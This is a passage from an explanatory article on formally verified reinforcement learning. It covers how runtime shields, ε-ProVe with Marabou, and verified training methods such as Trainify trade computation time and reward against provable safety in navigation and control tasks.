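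Researchers trained more than 250 policies on each of two navigation tasks with plain PPO. In the simpler task, Particle World, the five best policies had no collisions in 100 test runs, but the verifier found unsafe decisions in all five. A full shield prevented collisions by overriding 5% to 11% of actions. With the shield on, an episode took 31 to 40 times as long to compute.

The improved version first uses ε-ProVe, a sampling method, to divide the inputs into regions that are probably safe and regions that aren't. The exact verifier Marabou then checks the probably safe regions and moves any with a counterexample to the unsafe group. That group had about 60,000 regions on average, too many to search quickly at every step, so the method merges them into fewer, larger ones. The shield runs only when the current input lies in one of these merged regions. They include some safe inputs, so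 the shield sometimes runs unnecessarily, which takes extra time but doesn't affect safety.

In Particle World, the shield was active 29% to 45% of the time, and total computing time fell by 41% to 65%. In the second task, mapless navigation, it fell by 21% to 71%. However, Corsi and colleagues skipped exact verification in this task to save time, so the decision to switch off the shield relied on sampling.

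The guarantee applies to the policy and shield together, not to the policy alone. A shield can also lower the reward because it doesn't choose the best safe action.

### What verified training costs

Bounds over many steps take a long time to compute, especially when they must be recomputed after every training update. Wu and colleagues reduce this time by splitting a long horizon into shorter stretches and using the bounds at the end of one as the starting region for the next. In lane following, this cut the time for 20 rounds of training with 20-step bounds on one small part of the starting region from 185.5 to 24.8 seconds. For the shield, exactly verifying a Particle World policy took about two hours. This is done only once, but a new policy would need its own check.

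Trainify is subject to state explosion, since dividing each of six variables into ten intervals gives a million boxes. Jin and colleagues limit the growth by splitting boxes only along variables that appear in the property. Some counterexamples arise only because the boxes are too coarse, and Trainify splits those boxes too, which adds rounds of training. One check of the pole-balancing task took almost an hour.

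Training a policy to pass verification can also make it cautious. In lane following, the controller with the 80-step proof earned 44% less reward than the best baseline. In the other tasks the reduction was at most 16%, and among moving obstacles the car earned slightly more than any baseline. Whether such a reduction is acceptable depends on how much the last fraction of a percent of safety matters.

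All three approaches also need a model of the dynamics. Wu and colleagues use networks with two layers of 6 to 16 neurons to approximate the motion of cars and drones. Their proofs hold for these approximations, but the physical system may behave differently. If a designer knows the largest possible error per step, the verifier can widen its bounds to cover it, but the extra width can accumulate over the horizon. ReCORS instead learns a model and measures its errors, but it gives only a probability of safety.

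These methods also concentrate on rules that the policy must never break. Wu and colleagues set every cost limit to zero in their experiments. They say that other limits are possible, but training would enforce those only on average, without a proof. Such methods could therefore prove that the delivery robot stays within its battery limit, but could not prove the same for its intrusion limit.
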